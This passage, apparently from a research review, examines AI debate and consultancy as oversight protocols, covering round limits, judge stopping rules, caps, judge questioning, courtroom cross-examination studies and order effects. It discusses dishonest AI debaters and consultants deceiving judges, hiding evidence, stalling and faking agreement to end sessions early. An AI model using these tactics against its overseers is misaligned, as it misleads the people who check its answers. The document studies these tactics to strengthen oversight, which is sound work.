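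Unequal amounts of text can also distort comparisons between protocols. If two debaters each have the same word limit as a single consultant, the judge gets twice as much to read in a debate, so debate might do better only because it supplies more information. Khan and colleagues doubled the consultant's allowance in their later experiments to rule this out, and debate still outperformed consultancy.

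Michael and colleagues chose their limit of 750 characters, around 130 words, by trial and error. In pilot sessions, debaters didn't always use a longer allowance, and they sometimes struggled to make a coherent case with a shorter one. Three teams have now settled on speeches of roughly 100 to 150 words, so that length is a sensible starting point for similar questions, though a dispute about a long contract or a large program may need more.

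### Adding rounds for judges that don't tire

Researchers can use AI judges to study the number of rounds without the effects of fatigue, because a model can judge the same debate after one round, two rounds and so on, with no memory of the earlier sessions. Khan and colleagues found the drop in accuracy among weaker AI judges in a test of this kind, which had up to six rounds on 400 questions and used GPT-4-Turbo as both debaters.

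GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy dropped significantly, while GPT-4-Turbo's stayed about the same. None of the AI judges gained from more rounds of debate, and the best results came after one or two.

The weaker model may have had trouble following a longer exchange. Khan and colleagues also suggest that dishonest debaters grow more persuasive, but this seems to conflict with another of their measurements. They had GPT-4-Turbo rate how convincing each of 16 draft speeches was so that they could choose the strongest. From round to round, its ratings fell for the dishonest debater's drafts and rose for the honest debater's. Both findings could be true if extra rounds help a capable judge spot the dishonest debater but confuse a weak judge. The ratings are only indirect evidence, however, because GPT-4-Turbo compared each draft with a stock reply from the opponent, not a real one.

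In consultancy, by contrast, accuracy rose with the number of rounds. Both honest and dishonest consultants became less persuasive as the AI judge asked more questions, and Khan and colleagues suggest that the judge was becoming less inclined to accept whatever it was told. Probing a single expert takes time, so it is reasonable to allow a consultancy more rounds than a debate, though this won't necessarily make it as accurate. Michael and colleagues' human judges spent more rounds on consultancies than on debates and still judged them less accurately.

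Later results with AI judges are mixed on whether adding a round helps. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, found no benefit from rebuttals. In August, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reported a benefit, but only for a weak judge. That benefit is hard to reconcile with GPT-3.5-Turbo's decline, although one rebuttal is a much smaller addition than three or four extra rounds. A weak judge might need the first reply but lose track of later ones.

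Sometimes a debate of any length helps the judge little. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included tasks on which the judge had the same information as the debaters. According to Carro and colleagues, debate on those tasks was little better than having the judge answer directly, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

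Results from AI judges also don't transfer reliably to people. Carro and colleagues had AI models judge debates on the same questions as their human participants, again over three rounds. The human judges' accuracy rose by 16 points. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance, and Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72% to 48%, while GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%. The models' training data probably included many of the relevant facts, so they had less to gain from the debates and more correct initial answers to lose. Someone who used Gemma's results to choose the length of a debate might conclude that zero rounds was best and drop a protocol that helps human judges.

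AI judges are more useful for finding out what goes wrong in later rounds. If a model gets a question right after two rounds and wrong after five, the speeches in between may contain a repeated quotation, a new falsehood that nobody answered or a change of subject. These debates would be worth showing to human judges, some of whom would see two rounds and others five. Both versions take only a few minutes to read, so fatigue would be unlikely to explain a difference in accuracy.

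## Deciding when the judge may stop

A judge who can end the session at any time, as in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, has to weigh what another round might reveal against the effort of following it. Their scoring system makes this tradeoff a calculation, and their failed debates show how people misjudge it.

### A price for each round

The judge's score for a session was:

log2(final credence in the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge chose to continue)

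The judge's score has two parts. The first is 0 if the judge ends with 100% confidence in the right answer, −1 at 50% and −2 at 25%. The second subtracts 0.05 each time the judge continues. The researchers ranked judges by their average score but paid them by the hour, regardless of score.

The logarithm gives judges a reason to state what they believe. Suppose a judge thinks an answer has an 80% chance of being right. The judge's expected score is −0.72 for stating 80% but −0.92 for stating 95%, because the higher number gains a little if the answer is right and loses a lot if it is wrong.

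0.72 is also this judge's uncertainty in bits, by the standard measure. For a credence p, the uncertainty is −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p), which is 1 bit at 50% and falls to 0 at certainty. A calibrated judge who stops now expects a loss equal to their current uncertainty. One who continues for another round expects to lose the uncertainty that remains afterwards, plus 0.05. So another round is worthwhile only if the judge expects it to remove more than 0.05 bits.

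Suppose the judge at 80% sees a 0.8 chance that the next round will support the current favourite, raising the credence to 90%, and a 0.2 chance that it will undermine the favourite, lowering the credence to 40%. The weighted average is still 80%, as it must be, because a judge who expected to end up higher on average should already be higher. Uncertainty would fall to 0.47 bits in the first case and rise to 0.97 in the second, averaging 0.57. The round would therefore remove about 0.15 bits on average, more than the 0.05 needed to make it worthwhile, so the judge should continue.

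Once the judge's credence is above about 99.4%, less than 0.05 bits of uncertainty remain, so even a round that settled the question would remove too little uncertainty to be worth running. Below that level, the decision depends on how far the next round could move the credence. If the round is equally likely to move it up or down by the same amount, that amount has to be at least about 13 percentage points to justify the round for a judge at 50%, 10 for a judge at 80% and 8 for a judge at 90%.

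Michael and colleagues set the penalty for each round at 0.05, reasoning that a judge at 90% confidence would gain from another round even if it raised confidence by only two points. But a calibrated judge can't count on a rise, so the penalty discourages more rounds than this reasoning suggests. An organisation that cares more about accuracy could set the penalty at 0.01, and the confidence level above which no further round is worthwhile would rise to 99.9%.

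Looking only one round ahead can also make a judge stop too early. A judge might use one round to request a passage and need the next to hear what it means. The first round alone may remove almost no uncertainty, but the two rounds are worth having if together they remove more than 0.10 bits.

High uncertainty alone is not a reason to continue. In another debate about Pashkov and the Cubans, this time between two copies of GPT-4, the judge stayed at 50% round after round while both sides repeated the same quotation. After seven rounds, the judge wrote "circular at this point" and chose the right answer with 65% confidence, which scores −0.92 with six continuations. The judge had started at 60%, and stopping there would have scored −0.74.

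### When the judge is too sure

The rule depends on the judge's own estimate of the remaining uncertainty. In the human debates, judgments made with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. A judge who is 95% confident believes that 0.29 bits of uncertainty remain, but at 88% accuracy the real figure is 0.53, nearly twice as much. The gap is wider for a judge who is 99.5% confident, who would stop no matter what the next round might contain.

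More debate could not have removed all of this uncertainty, because some of the questions were faulty. If the confident judgments included a typical share of faulty questions, more debate could have raised accuracy from 88% to at most about 92.5%. That would still have removed about 0.15 bits of uncertainty, enough to justify almost three rounds.

Below 90%, judges in human debates tended to be underconfident, so they may have requested some rounds they didn't need. This is the less serious mistake, since an unnecessary round lowers the score by 0.05, while ending at 99% on the wrong answer lowers it by 6.6. The average score in human debates was −0.89, and the deductions for continuing account for at most 0.14 of that. In human consultancies the average was −1.24, so judges would have scored better on average by answering 50% at the start and stopping there.

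In 2026, Carro and colleagues also found overconfidence in people who had just read a debate. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time. With a cut-off of 75, accuracy was almost the same, at 74%. Requiring judges to reach 85 instead of 75 before they could stop would therefore have barely improved accuracy.

An organisation can correct for this by replacing the judge's stated credence with how often the judge has been right at that credence. If a judge who states 95% has been right 88% of the time, the calculation should start from 88%. Measuring this takes a fair number of sessions with known answers, because most judges will reach 95% in only some of them.

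### Stopping too soon

Of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, 25% had lasted only one round. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and ended the session before anyone could answer the argument that had caused the change. For consultancies, the figures were 8% and 4%.

These percentages come from about 24 failed debates, so they represent about six and two debates, respectively. If one more round had led the judge to the right answer in all eight, accuracy would have risen from 84% to just under 90%, but the true benefit would probably be smaller. Michael and colleagues looked for causes only in failed debates, so their analysis doesn't show how many one-round debates ended correctly.

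One of the six concerned a story called "The Avenger", in which a man named Robert, bred for pure logic, kills his creator. The judge had to decide whether Robert felt anything about it. The honest debater quoted a passage in which a tear runs down Robert's cheek, while the dishonest debater quoted Robert calling himself "a being of logic" who did not understand hate, fear, joy or love. The judge assigned 70% probability to the wrong answer and stopped, explaining that "there is likely to be no follow up". But there was an obvious follow-up about timing, because Robert makes that speech before the killing and sheds the tear after it.

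Michael and colleagues call this a highly confident judgment, but at 70% credence the judge still had 0.88 bits of uncertainty and must have known the question was open. The judge's mistake was assuming the next round would bring nothing new, which better calibration of the final credence would not have prevented.

Judges may also have felt a penalty of more than 0.05 per round. Michael and colleagues suspect that they failed to account for the time and effort of judging another round. If that effort felt like a further penalty of 0.10 bits, the judge at 80% in the worked example would see almost no reason to continue. Tiredness would presumably make another round feel harder, so a judge might settle for less evidence late in the day. An organisation could check for this by comparing how many rounds its judges choose at the beginning and end of a shift.

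Letting the debaters decide when to stop, as in the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, doesn't solve the problem. Michael and colleagues tried something similar in their pilot sessions, where judges stayed silent and the debaters continued until both agreed to end the debate. These often ended too early as well, because honest debaters, who knew the story, overestimated how convincing they had been.

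### Minimums, extra rounds and caps

The simplest remedy is to require at least two rounds. This adds about a minute of reading to a debate that would have ended after one. It is especially useful when both sides write their opening statements simultaneously, because neither side answers the other until round two.

Requiring a minimum number of rounds may add little if the second speaker has already replied to the first. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested a protocol in which one AI model answers a question and another criticises the answer. On code and logic problems, a single independent critique provided most of the benefit of debate. The strength of the judge may matter too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a deliberately weakened AI judge given one extra rebuttal was nearly as accurate as the normal judge without it.

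A higher minimum is harder to justify because it makes the judge sit through extra rounds in easy sessions. These rounds can be harmful, since the weaker AI judges that Khan and colleagues tested grew less accurate after the second round.

Michael and colleagues also suggest requiring one more round whenever the judge changes sides. This adds no rounds to sessions in which the judge never does. The judge in the human debate about Pashkov continued voluntarily after changing sides, and the extra round settled the matter. The rule gives the side the judge has just turned against a chance to answer, if it can see the judge's credence.

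A swing is better defined by the size of the change in the judge's estimate, say 20 points in either direction, than by whether the estimate crosses 50%. Under a 50% rule, a judge who goes from 49% to 51% has to continue, while one who drops from 95% to 55% may stop, despite having far more reason to hear a reply. A 20-point rule would catch that drop and most real changes of mind. Either rule could keep a wavering judge going indefinitely, so it needs a cap on the number of rounds.

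Their other suggestion is to reward correct verdicts more. This could help judges who stop because they are impatient, as the judge of "The Avenger" may have done. It does less for judges who are sure of a wrong answer, because they see nothing to gain from continuing. A minimum number of rounds applies to both kinds of judge.

A hard cap limits the judge's workload, but it brings back final speeches that nobody can answer, so Michael and colleagues recommend leaving the length open. A compromise is to set the cap well above the usual length, so that few sessions reach it. In their human debates, a cap of six rounds would rarely have applied. Consultancies were longer and their length varied about twice as much, so the same cap would have cut off many more.

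Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, simulated lowering a cap on the number of rounds in discussions among AI models. Under 1% of discussions reached a cap of eight rounds without a decision, compared with about 3% for a cap of six and about 8% for a cap of four. The four-round cap also reduced accuracy by roughly one percentage point. The simulation used invented scores, so these numbers are only a guide to how the effects grow as the cap is lowered.

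### When the losing side plays for time

Unlike an impatient judge, a debater who is behind wants to keep going. If only the final verdict counts, a debater at 20% would lose everything by stopping now, and so has no reason not to ask for another round. The debater who is ahead wants the session to end immediately, whether or not the lead is deserved.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran debates about physics puzzles at OpenAI in 2019, which they describe in *Writeup*. In one, the honest debater asked what would happen if the density of an iceberg varied from place to place. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater pretended not to understand the question and asked a different one. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections each side had answered. These free-form debates did not work reliably even when very capable judges spent about an hour on them, so giving the judge more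 time was not enough.

Michael and colleagues decided against penalizing the debaters for length as well as the judge, because a debater who expected to lose would then want to lose quickly and might argue badly on purpose. An honest debater who was behind after one round could avoid a 0.05 penalty by giving up when the judge most needed a reply.

They scored each debater on the logarithm of the judge's final credence in that debater's answer. This already makes stalling risky, because a debater who drags out a losing case and falls from 20% to 1% loses another 4.3 bits, whereas under win-or-lose scoring both would count as the same loss. Only the judge was penalized for length and only the judge could end the session, so a debater with nothing new to say could not force it to continue.

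Debate rules can also make stalling harder. Barnes and colleagues had debaters pick one disputed objection after each round and argue only about that in the next, so each round covered less ground than the last. They limited the number of rounds and aimed for a final transcript that a judge could read and decide on within ten minutes. Another rule let a debater return to an earlier round if the opponent's answer to a question had changed. They noticed that a losing debater could keep going back forever, so they had to rely on the participants' good faith, which would be unwise with an AI system trained to win.

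A judge who reaches the cap also needs an option besides guessing. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater should be able to win by showing that a question is too hard to settle in the space available. In their example, Alice says that a game will last more than 100 moves, and Bob tries to beat her in fewer. If he fails, she has proved her point. Evasive answers don't show that a question is too hard, so a judge should give an "undecided" verdict only if the debaters have engaged with the question. Otherwise, a losing debater could get a draw by stalling.

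### What sequential testing adds

*Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) addresses a similar problem in statistics. An investigator first decides how often each kind of wrong choice is acceptable, then collects cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose. If both limits are 5%, collection stops when the data are about 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. A judge who began at 50% would then have a credence of 95%. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

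This result assumes that every observation comes from the same known source and is independent of the rest. In a debate, two people with opposite aims choose what the judge sees, and later speeches may repeat earlier ones. A judge who waited to be 95% confident could wait forever if both sides had run out of evidence. The penalty per round avoids this, because it lets the judge stop at 60% when nothing more is coming. A fixed threshold also fails if the judge is overconfident. If judges who feel 95% confident are right only 88% of the time, the odds of a correct verdict are about 7 to 1 instead of 19 to 1.

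Morandi tried Wald's test on discussions in which three AI models try to agree on an answer. After each round, another AI model scored their agreement from 0 to 1, and the test used the score to decide whether to stop. On school arithmetic problems, it stopped the discussion after an average of 1.01 rounds. Accuracy was 97%, compared with 99% when discussions always ran for five rounds, a difference that could be due to chance. On multiple-choice exam questions, 99.5% of discussions ran to the eight-round limit.

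The test did poorly on the exam questions because the models agreed just as strongly when they were wrong as when they were right. In a trial set of 40 questions, the average agreement score was 0.95 for wrong answers and 0.93 for right ones, so the score could not be used to tell them apart. The same trial is worth running with human judges. If their credences after two rounds are as high in the sessions they get wrong as in those they get right, those credences should not be used to decide when a session ends.

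Morandi also warns that a model could trigger an early stop by producing wrong answers that look like agreement, but does not test this. In a debate this danger is always present, because the dishonest side gains whenever the judge becomes sure too soon.

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) describes a system that decides after each round whether to stop. A program finds past discussions that looked similar at that stage and makes a cautious estimate of how often they had reached the right answer. If the estimate is high enough, the system acts on the current answer. If not, it continues, and at the last permitted round it passes the case to a person. Human judges could work in the same way, with a second judge taking the unresolved cases, but there could be many of these. If an organisation demands 95% accuracy and its judges achieve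 only 88% when they feel surest, almost every session will run to the last permitted round and then need another judge.

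## Letting the judge ask questions: what courtroom research shows

Asking questions takes a judge more effort than just reading, because the judge has to notice what is missing, put it into words and wait for a reply. Oversight experiments and research on trials both suggest that asking adds little when two opponents are already attacking each other's claims. A judge alone with one expert has to ask questions, but often can't get the answer that matters.

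### Questions during a debate

In their final test, Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate in static debates, which they only read, and interactive ones, where they could write to the debaters after each round. This surprised the researchers, because a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever seems most doubtful.

Each version had roughly 240 verdicts, so the comparison has a margin of error of about six percentage points and could have missed a small benefit or harm from letting the judge ask questions. Interaction lowered accuracy in a larger test on 400 questions, in which GPT-4-Turbo asked questions during the debates and several AI models judged the resulting debates.

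The most common problem in the failed debates was that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. This may explain why questions didn't help, since a judge who has never seen the story can't ask for a passage without knowing it exists. Debaters' failure to address a judge's concern contributed to only 5% of the failed debates, or about one in ten of the failed interactive debates.

Questions may still help a judge know how much to trust the verdict, since human judges seem to have been somewhat better calibrated in the interactive debates. Questions can also expose a misunderstanding, which the silent judge in Irving and Askell's first trial never did. But the judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues could comment in every round, and they still misread or misinterpreted the question in 17% of the failed debates, or about four sessions.

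### One expert and nobody to contradict it

Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the failed human consultancies, the judge had not managed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. The figure was 74% in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

These failures made up about 14% of all consultancies in the first experiment and 16% in the second. If judges had obtained the evidence and decided correctly in all of these cases, accuracy would have risen from 74% to about 88% in the first experiment and from 78% to 94% in the second. Both figures are higher than judges' accuracy in debate, so these failures are common enough to explain the whole gap between debate and consultancy.

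By the end of a human consultancy, judges had seen an average of 5.8% of the story, compared with 3.5% in a human debate. They were still less accurate, because a dishonest consultant had chosen what to show them. Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time.

GPT-4 was much worse at deceiving judges. They were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one, perhaps because its false arguments were clumsy enough to recognize. Better models will probably be harder to catch. Khan and colleagues had consultants write several drafts and submit the most persuasive one. This helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones and lowered an AI judge's accuracy.

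Michael and colleagues saw careful questioning draw out the right evidence in some sessions. But it often fails, because a judge who asks for evidence against the consultant's answer and gets none can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it.

Such a reply should barely change a judge's confidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that an honest consultant offers no contrary evidence 90% of the time and a dishonest one offers none 80% of the time. An empty reply then moves a judge from 50% to 53% confidence in the consultant's answer. Five empty replies would take the judge to 64% if each were independent of the others. But a consultant who hides a passage the first time will probably hide it the fifth time too, so the judge should stay close to 53%.

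A better question is one an honest consultant can always answer, such as which three sentences follow a quotation. Software can check the answer against the source. If honest consultants answer 98% of the time and dishonest ones refuse 40% of the time, a refusal raises the probability that the consultant is dishonest from 50% to 95%. The judge can learn more from one such question than from an hour of asking whether there is anything else they should know.

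### When witnesses change their answers

Lawyers have long used cross-examination to question witnesses who may be lying. The opposing side questions the witness in front of a judge or jury. (The protocol of the same name in debate theory consists only of pointing to one faulty step, without any questioning.) Many lawyers think courtroom cross-examination is the best way to get at the truth and that an honest witness has nothing to fear from it.

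Psychologists have tested that belief, mostly with children. *Disorder in the courtroom* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012) reviews the results. In the first experiment based on real court transcripts, Zajac and Hayne (2003) took 5- and 6-year-olds on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked each child four yes-or-no questions about the visit. Eight months after that, an interviewer tried to talk the child out of all four answers, right or wrong, with lines such as "I think someone just told you to say that."

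Of these children, 85% changed at least one answer and 33% changed all of them. They were as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one, and their final accuracy was no better than chance. In a repeat of the experiment, children aged 9 and 10 did better. They were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but they still changed 43% of their right answers.

Adults change their testimony under cross-examination too. In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony* (Valentine and Maras, 2011), people watched a film of a crime, and half of them then discussed it with a fellow witness who passed on false details. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined everyone, aiming to change their testimony on four points. Seventy-three percent changed at least one, nobody changed all four, and accuracy fell by 26%. Witnesses in both groups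 changed right answers as well as wrong ones.

Part of the damage could come from hearing the same questions again. To test this, O'Neill and Zajac (2012) asked some children the original, plain questions a second time. Those children also became less accurate, but accuracy fell several times more after cross-examination. Most of the harm therefore came from pressure and confusing wording rather than repetition.

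The children hadn't forgotten what happened, either. In another reviewed experiment, a different adult asked the plain questions again a week after the cross-examination, and their accuracy returned to its earlier level. This adult had been on the original trip, which may have made it easier for the children to say what they remembered.

None of this shows what happens over a long examination. Zajac and her colleagues asked at most 40 questions, while many child witnesses in real trials testify for several hours, sometimes over more than one day. Zajac and her colleagues suggest that longer questioning gives a child more chances to get confused, and that some children may agree with the lawyer just to make it stop. Researchers can't ethically test this by questioning children for hours.

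Courtroom research does offer a warning that applies to AI. If an expert abandons right and wrong answers equally often, the judge can't learn from a retreat whether the answer was wrong. An organisation can test a particular model for this by challenging it equally hard on answers known to be right and answers known to be wrong. Khan and colleagues found that models told to defend a wrong answer often conceded, and they reduced the problem by choosing wrong answers that were plausible enough to argue for. A judge might learn to wait for such a concession, but training a model to persuade gives it a strong incentive not to concede.

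### What the listeners learn

Listeners can learn more from cross-examination even when the witness does worse under it. In 1988, Turtle and Wells showed a film of a staged abduction to 8-year-olds, 12-year-olds and adults. The next day, each viewer answered ten ordinary questions and ten cross-examination questions, and every age group did worse on the cross-examination questions. The researchers then showed recordings of the child witnesses to mock jurors, who had to work out what had happened in the film. The jurors found the cross-examination more useful for this than the ordinary questioning.

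Preliminary evidence from Zajac and Hayne points the same way, with jurors able to tell whether a witness had changed an answer towards the truth or away from it. Other results are less encouraging, as adults judging whether a child is lying can remain close to chance even after hearing a cross-examination. Few studies have measured whether cross-examination helps the listener, so it would be unwise to assume that it does, or to infer from the witness's errors that it doesn't.

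Listeners seem to notice when questioning is unfair. In a 2012 experiment, mock jurors heard a child withdraw an allegation of abuse. The withdrawal affected their verdicts when the questions had suited the child's age, but the conviction rate did not drop significantly when the questions had been inappropriate.

In real trials, hard questioning can even accompany the verdict the questioner is trying to avoid. Evans, Lee and Lyon analysed transcripts of 46 child sexual abuse trials and could predict 83% of the outcomes from the complexity of the defence lawyers' questions. More complex questions were associated with guilty verdicts. Jurors may have felt sorry for the child or been impressed that the child stood up to the questioning, but defence lawyers may also have resorted to confusing questions when the case against their client was strong.

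### Long trials and jurors' own questions

Jurors resemble oversight judges more closely than witnesses do, because they have to follow a dispute between experts and decide who is right. *Trial Complexity* (Heuer and Penrod, 1994) studied 160 real trials, 75 civil and 85 criminal, in US state and federal courts. The presiding judges described each trial, and their descriptions showed three components of complexity: difficult evidence, difficult law and the quantity of information. None was significantly related to whether the judge agreed with the jury's verdict.

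If large amounts of evidence overwhelmed jurors but not professional judges, the two should disagree more often in trials with more evidence. They didn't, which is mildly reassuring. But judge and jury can agree and both be wrong, and with 160 trials a correlation weaker than about 0.2 could easily go undetected. Jurors can also pool what they remember, whereas the person overseeing an AI debate may be working alone.

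Heuer and Penrod also ran two field experiments on whether jurors should ask questions. In the first, reported in *Increasing Jurors' Participation In Trials* (1988), they randomly decided which of 67 Wisconsin trials would allow juror questions and which would allow note-taking. The second experiment consisted of the 160 trials, in which jurors put their questions to witnesses in writing.

Heuer and Penrod (1996) summarize both in *Increasing Juror Participation in Trials Through Note Taking and Question Asking*. They conclude that questions helped jurors understand the facts and eased their doubts about the evidence, but did not help get to the truth or alert the lawyers to issues that needed more work. These conclusions rest largely on questionnaires from the people in the courtroom, because the correct answers in the trials were not known.

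This fits well with Khan and colleagues' result. In both settings, two opposing sides had already been through the evidence, and the listener's questions uncovered little that was new. The agreement is informative because the studies differ in almost every other way. But jurors' questions add to questioning by both sides' lawyers. A consultancy is more like a trial in which only one side has a lawyer, so the juror results give no reason to drop the judge's questions there.

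The benefit that jurors did report can also mislead, because a judge whose doubts have eased will want to stop asking questions whether or not the answer is right. *Fresh Look at Jurors Questioning Witnesses* argues that common sense, experience and social science all show that jurors who can ask questions understand the evidence better. That may well be true, but a judge can understand each side's case better and still pick the wrong one.

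The trials also provide almost no evidence about how tiring it is to ask questions, because the jurors asked far too few to show an effect. According to The Jury Expert, a publication on trial practice, juries in the two experiments asked an average of 2.3 to 5.1 questions per trial, less than one an hour. A single oversight judge who asks two questions in a ten-minute session is asking at a rate of twelve an hour.

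### Taking notes

Most jurors took notes when the experimenters let them. Heuer and Penrod found no sign that note-taking improved jurors' recall of the evidence or caused the harms that critics had feared. The notes were accurate, writing them didn't distract jurors, and note-takers didn't dominate the deliberations.

In mock trials, people who take notes usually remember more. Much of the gain seems to come from the writing itself, since having the notes available later added little in some experiments. Real trials differ in many ways from an hour in a laboratory, so the findings from the two settings don't necessarily conflict.

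Recall matters less for a judge who reads text on a screen than for a juror, because the judge can scroll up to testimony that a juror would have heard only once. But the judge can't tell at a glance from the transcript which requests the expert never met. In the long consultancy about Pashkov, the decisive line had been on the screen since the third speech, and a fuller record would not have helped the judge see what it meant. A short list of open questions, with a note of what each answer would prove, might have helped more. Nobody seems to have tested this on oversight judges, but it would take little effort to try.

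### Putting a clock on the questions

Some courts limit how long lawyers may take at trial. *The Trouble with Trial Time Limits* (Engstrom, 2018) traces the practice in American civil trials. Such limits were unheard of before 1977 and rare throughout the 1980s, but are now widely accepted. Supporters say they save time and money and help jurors understand the case. Engstrom argues that many of these benefits are greatly exaggerated, and that strict limits can make a trial less thorough and its outcome less reliable.

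Gorton, a US district judge who almost always sets time limits, replies to Engstrom in *Time Limits in Civil Jury Trials*. He finds that lawyers overestimate the time they need by about half, so he starts from two thirds of what they request. If both sides together ask for 45 hours, he begins at 30 and adjusts. He allows between 15 minutes and an hour for opening statements, depending on the case. His law clerk keeps the time and counts each side's questioning against its limit, including cross-examination of the other side's witnesses. Time spent arguing about an objection counts against the side that loses it.

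Gorton says he has never had to cut off a lawyer mid-examination in more than 100 civil jury trials. He thinks time limits force lawyers to be selective and keep the goodwill of jurors, whose attention is limited. This is one judge's experience, and he did not compare how much jurors understood with and without them. It shows that time limits can be workable, but not that they make verdicts more accurate.

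His method of counting time against the questioner would backfire in a consultancy, because an evasive expert can use up the time with long answers. A lawyer can object to this, but a lay judge facing a fluent AI system may not realise it is happening. It would be safer to limit the length of each answer, as the debate experiments do, and to count the judge's questions separately. A judge with eight questions has a reason to choose them carefully, and the expert can't reduce that number by giving long answers.

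A fixed allowance of questions also has a drawback, because an expert who knows the judge has one question left knows its reply will go unchallenged. Hiding the remaining number from the expert would avoid this, just as debaters in an open-ended debate can't count on any speech going unanswered.

### Questioning a witness that doesn't tire

Two hours of fruitless questioning may at least wear down a human witness. A child, for example, may give in to a lawyer in order to go home. An AI expert has no such reason to give in, and its tenth answer can be as fluent as its first, so long questioning tires only the judge. Courtroom experience is therefore a poor argument for long consultancies.

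One way around this is to have a language model ask the questions. Khan and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between static consultancies, where GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions, and interactive ones, where people asked their own. This suggests that a human judge can hand over the questioning, the most laborious part of the job, without losing much accuracy. However, GPT-4-Turbo was also the consultant. If the questioner and consultant share a blind spot, the questioner won't probe it, and a questioner trying to help the consultant could ask easy questions that look tough.

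Lawyers and lay judges also differ in preparation, though less than it seems. Zajac and colleagues point out that lawyers can plan their general line of questioning but have to improvise the wording, which may be one reason their questions are so tangled. A lay judge can also plan before the session starts, while still fresh. For questions about a text, the judge might plan to ask the expert for the passage around every quotation, then for the strongest evidence for the other answer, and then what the expert would expect to find in the text if that answer were true.

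Judges should be more wary of copying lawyers' techniques. Legal textbooks advise lawyers to jump between topics when questioning the other side's witnesses, so that the witness can't see where the questions are leading. An AI system can probably keep up with these jumps more easily than the judge can. Lawyers also avoid open questions such as "What happened?" because the reply might hurt their case, even though such questions tend to bring out the most accurate accounts from children.

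In a consultancy, open questions are useful at the start, when the judge wants the expert to commit to an account. Later, they mostly let a dishonest expert choose what to talk about. Narrow requests that the judge or software can check are then a better use of the time, and once the planned requests run out, the judge has little to gain from improvising for another hour.

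## Ordering the speeches: anchoring and first impressions

One side's case reaches the judge before the other's, whether or not the judge asks questions. An order effect is a change in the decision caused only by who spoke first or last. In a primacy effect the earlier speech counts for too much, and in a recency effect the later one does. Anchoring, the pull of an early figure, claim or impression on later judgments, is a common source of primacy. For example, if the first debater calls a death a poisoning, the judge may read every fact about the dinner that preceded it as evidence of poison.

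Longer debates don't eliminate order effects, even though each speech becomes a smaller part of the whole. Judges interpret later speeches in light of their first impression, so they revise it less than they should. And if the sides take turns, one of them speaks last however many rounds there are.

### How each speech moves the judge

The best-known account is the belief-adjustment model, which the psychologists Hogarth and Einhorn published in 1992. The judge holds a belief S between 0 and 1, here the credence in one of the answers. Each speech has a strength s, from −1 (entirely against that answer) to +1 (entirely for it), and changes the belief as follows:

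- A supporting speech: new S = old S + β × (1 − old S) × s
- An opposing speech: new S = old S + α × old S × s

The weights α and β measure how strongly the judge reacts to opposing and supporting evidence. In the general form, which *Accumulating Evidence Based on Estimation* uses, the judge compares each item with a reference point R, so s − R replaces s; here R is zero.

A supporting speech raises a judge's belief by a fraction of its distance from certainty, and an opposing speech lowers it by a fraction of its current strength. A stronger belief falls further after opposing evidence than a weaker one does, and rises less after supporting evidence. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) describe this as a contrast or surprise effect in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*.

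Suppose the judge starts at 50%, both weights are 1, and every speech has a strength of 0.4 for its side. If the honest debater speaks first, the judge's credence in the right answer rises to 70%, and the dishonest reply removes four tenths of that, leaving 42%. If the dishonest debater speaks first, credence falls to 30%, and the honest reply adds four tenths of the remaining 70 points, bringing it to 58%, so changing the order of the same two speeches reverses the verdict.

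| Rounds | Credence in the right answer if the honest side speaks last | If the dishonest side speaks last | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 42% | 16 |
| 2 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| 3 | 62% | 38% | 24 |
| Very many | 62.5% | 37.5% | 25 |

After one round, the gap between the two speaking orders equals the product of the two speeches' strengths (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16) wherever the judge starts, so order matters most when both speakers are forceful. More rounds widen this gap, but the effect of the starting credence fades. After three rounds, a judge who began at 80% would be less than two points above one who began at 50%. This assumes that each new speech is as strong as the last, which won't hold if a debater keeps repeating old quotations.

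The same rule produces primacy if the judge reacts less to later speeches. Suppose the second speech gets half its weight, because the judge's attention has drifted or the judge has formed a view from the first speech. The honest side then ends at 56% if it speaks first and 44% if it speaks second. The two effects cancel when the second speech gets about 71% of its weight, so a fairly modest loss of attention can move the advantage from the last speaker to the first.

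Hogarth and Einhorn predicted that the order effect would depend on when people give their judgment. People who revise their belief after each item should show recency. Those who judge once at the end should show primacy if the task is short and simple, but recency if it is complex, because holding everything in mind until the end is too hard and so they update as they go.

Experiments have partly confirmed this. Tubbs, Messier and Knechel, in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, found no order effect when all the evidence pointed the same way. With mixed evidence, one experiment produced recency only when people judged step by step, and another produced it whether or not they did. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports that recency grew as the conflicting items moved further apart in strength, and that it persisted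 despite training meant to help people with the task. Debates present conflicting evidence by design, so their judges are exposed to this recency effect.

### Mock trials

In some mock-jury experiments, incriminating evidence counted for more when jurors heard it first, while in others alibis, eyewitness reports and DNA did when they came last. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, tested whether the timing of the judgments could explain these conflicting results.

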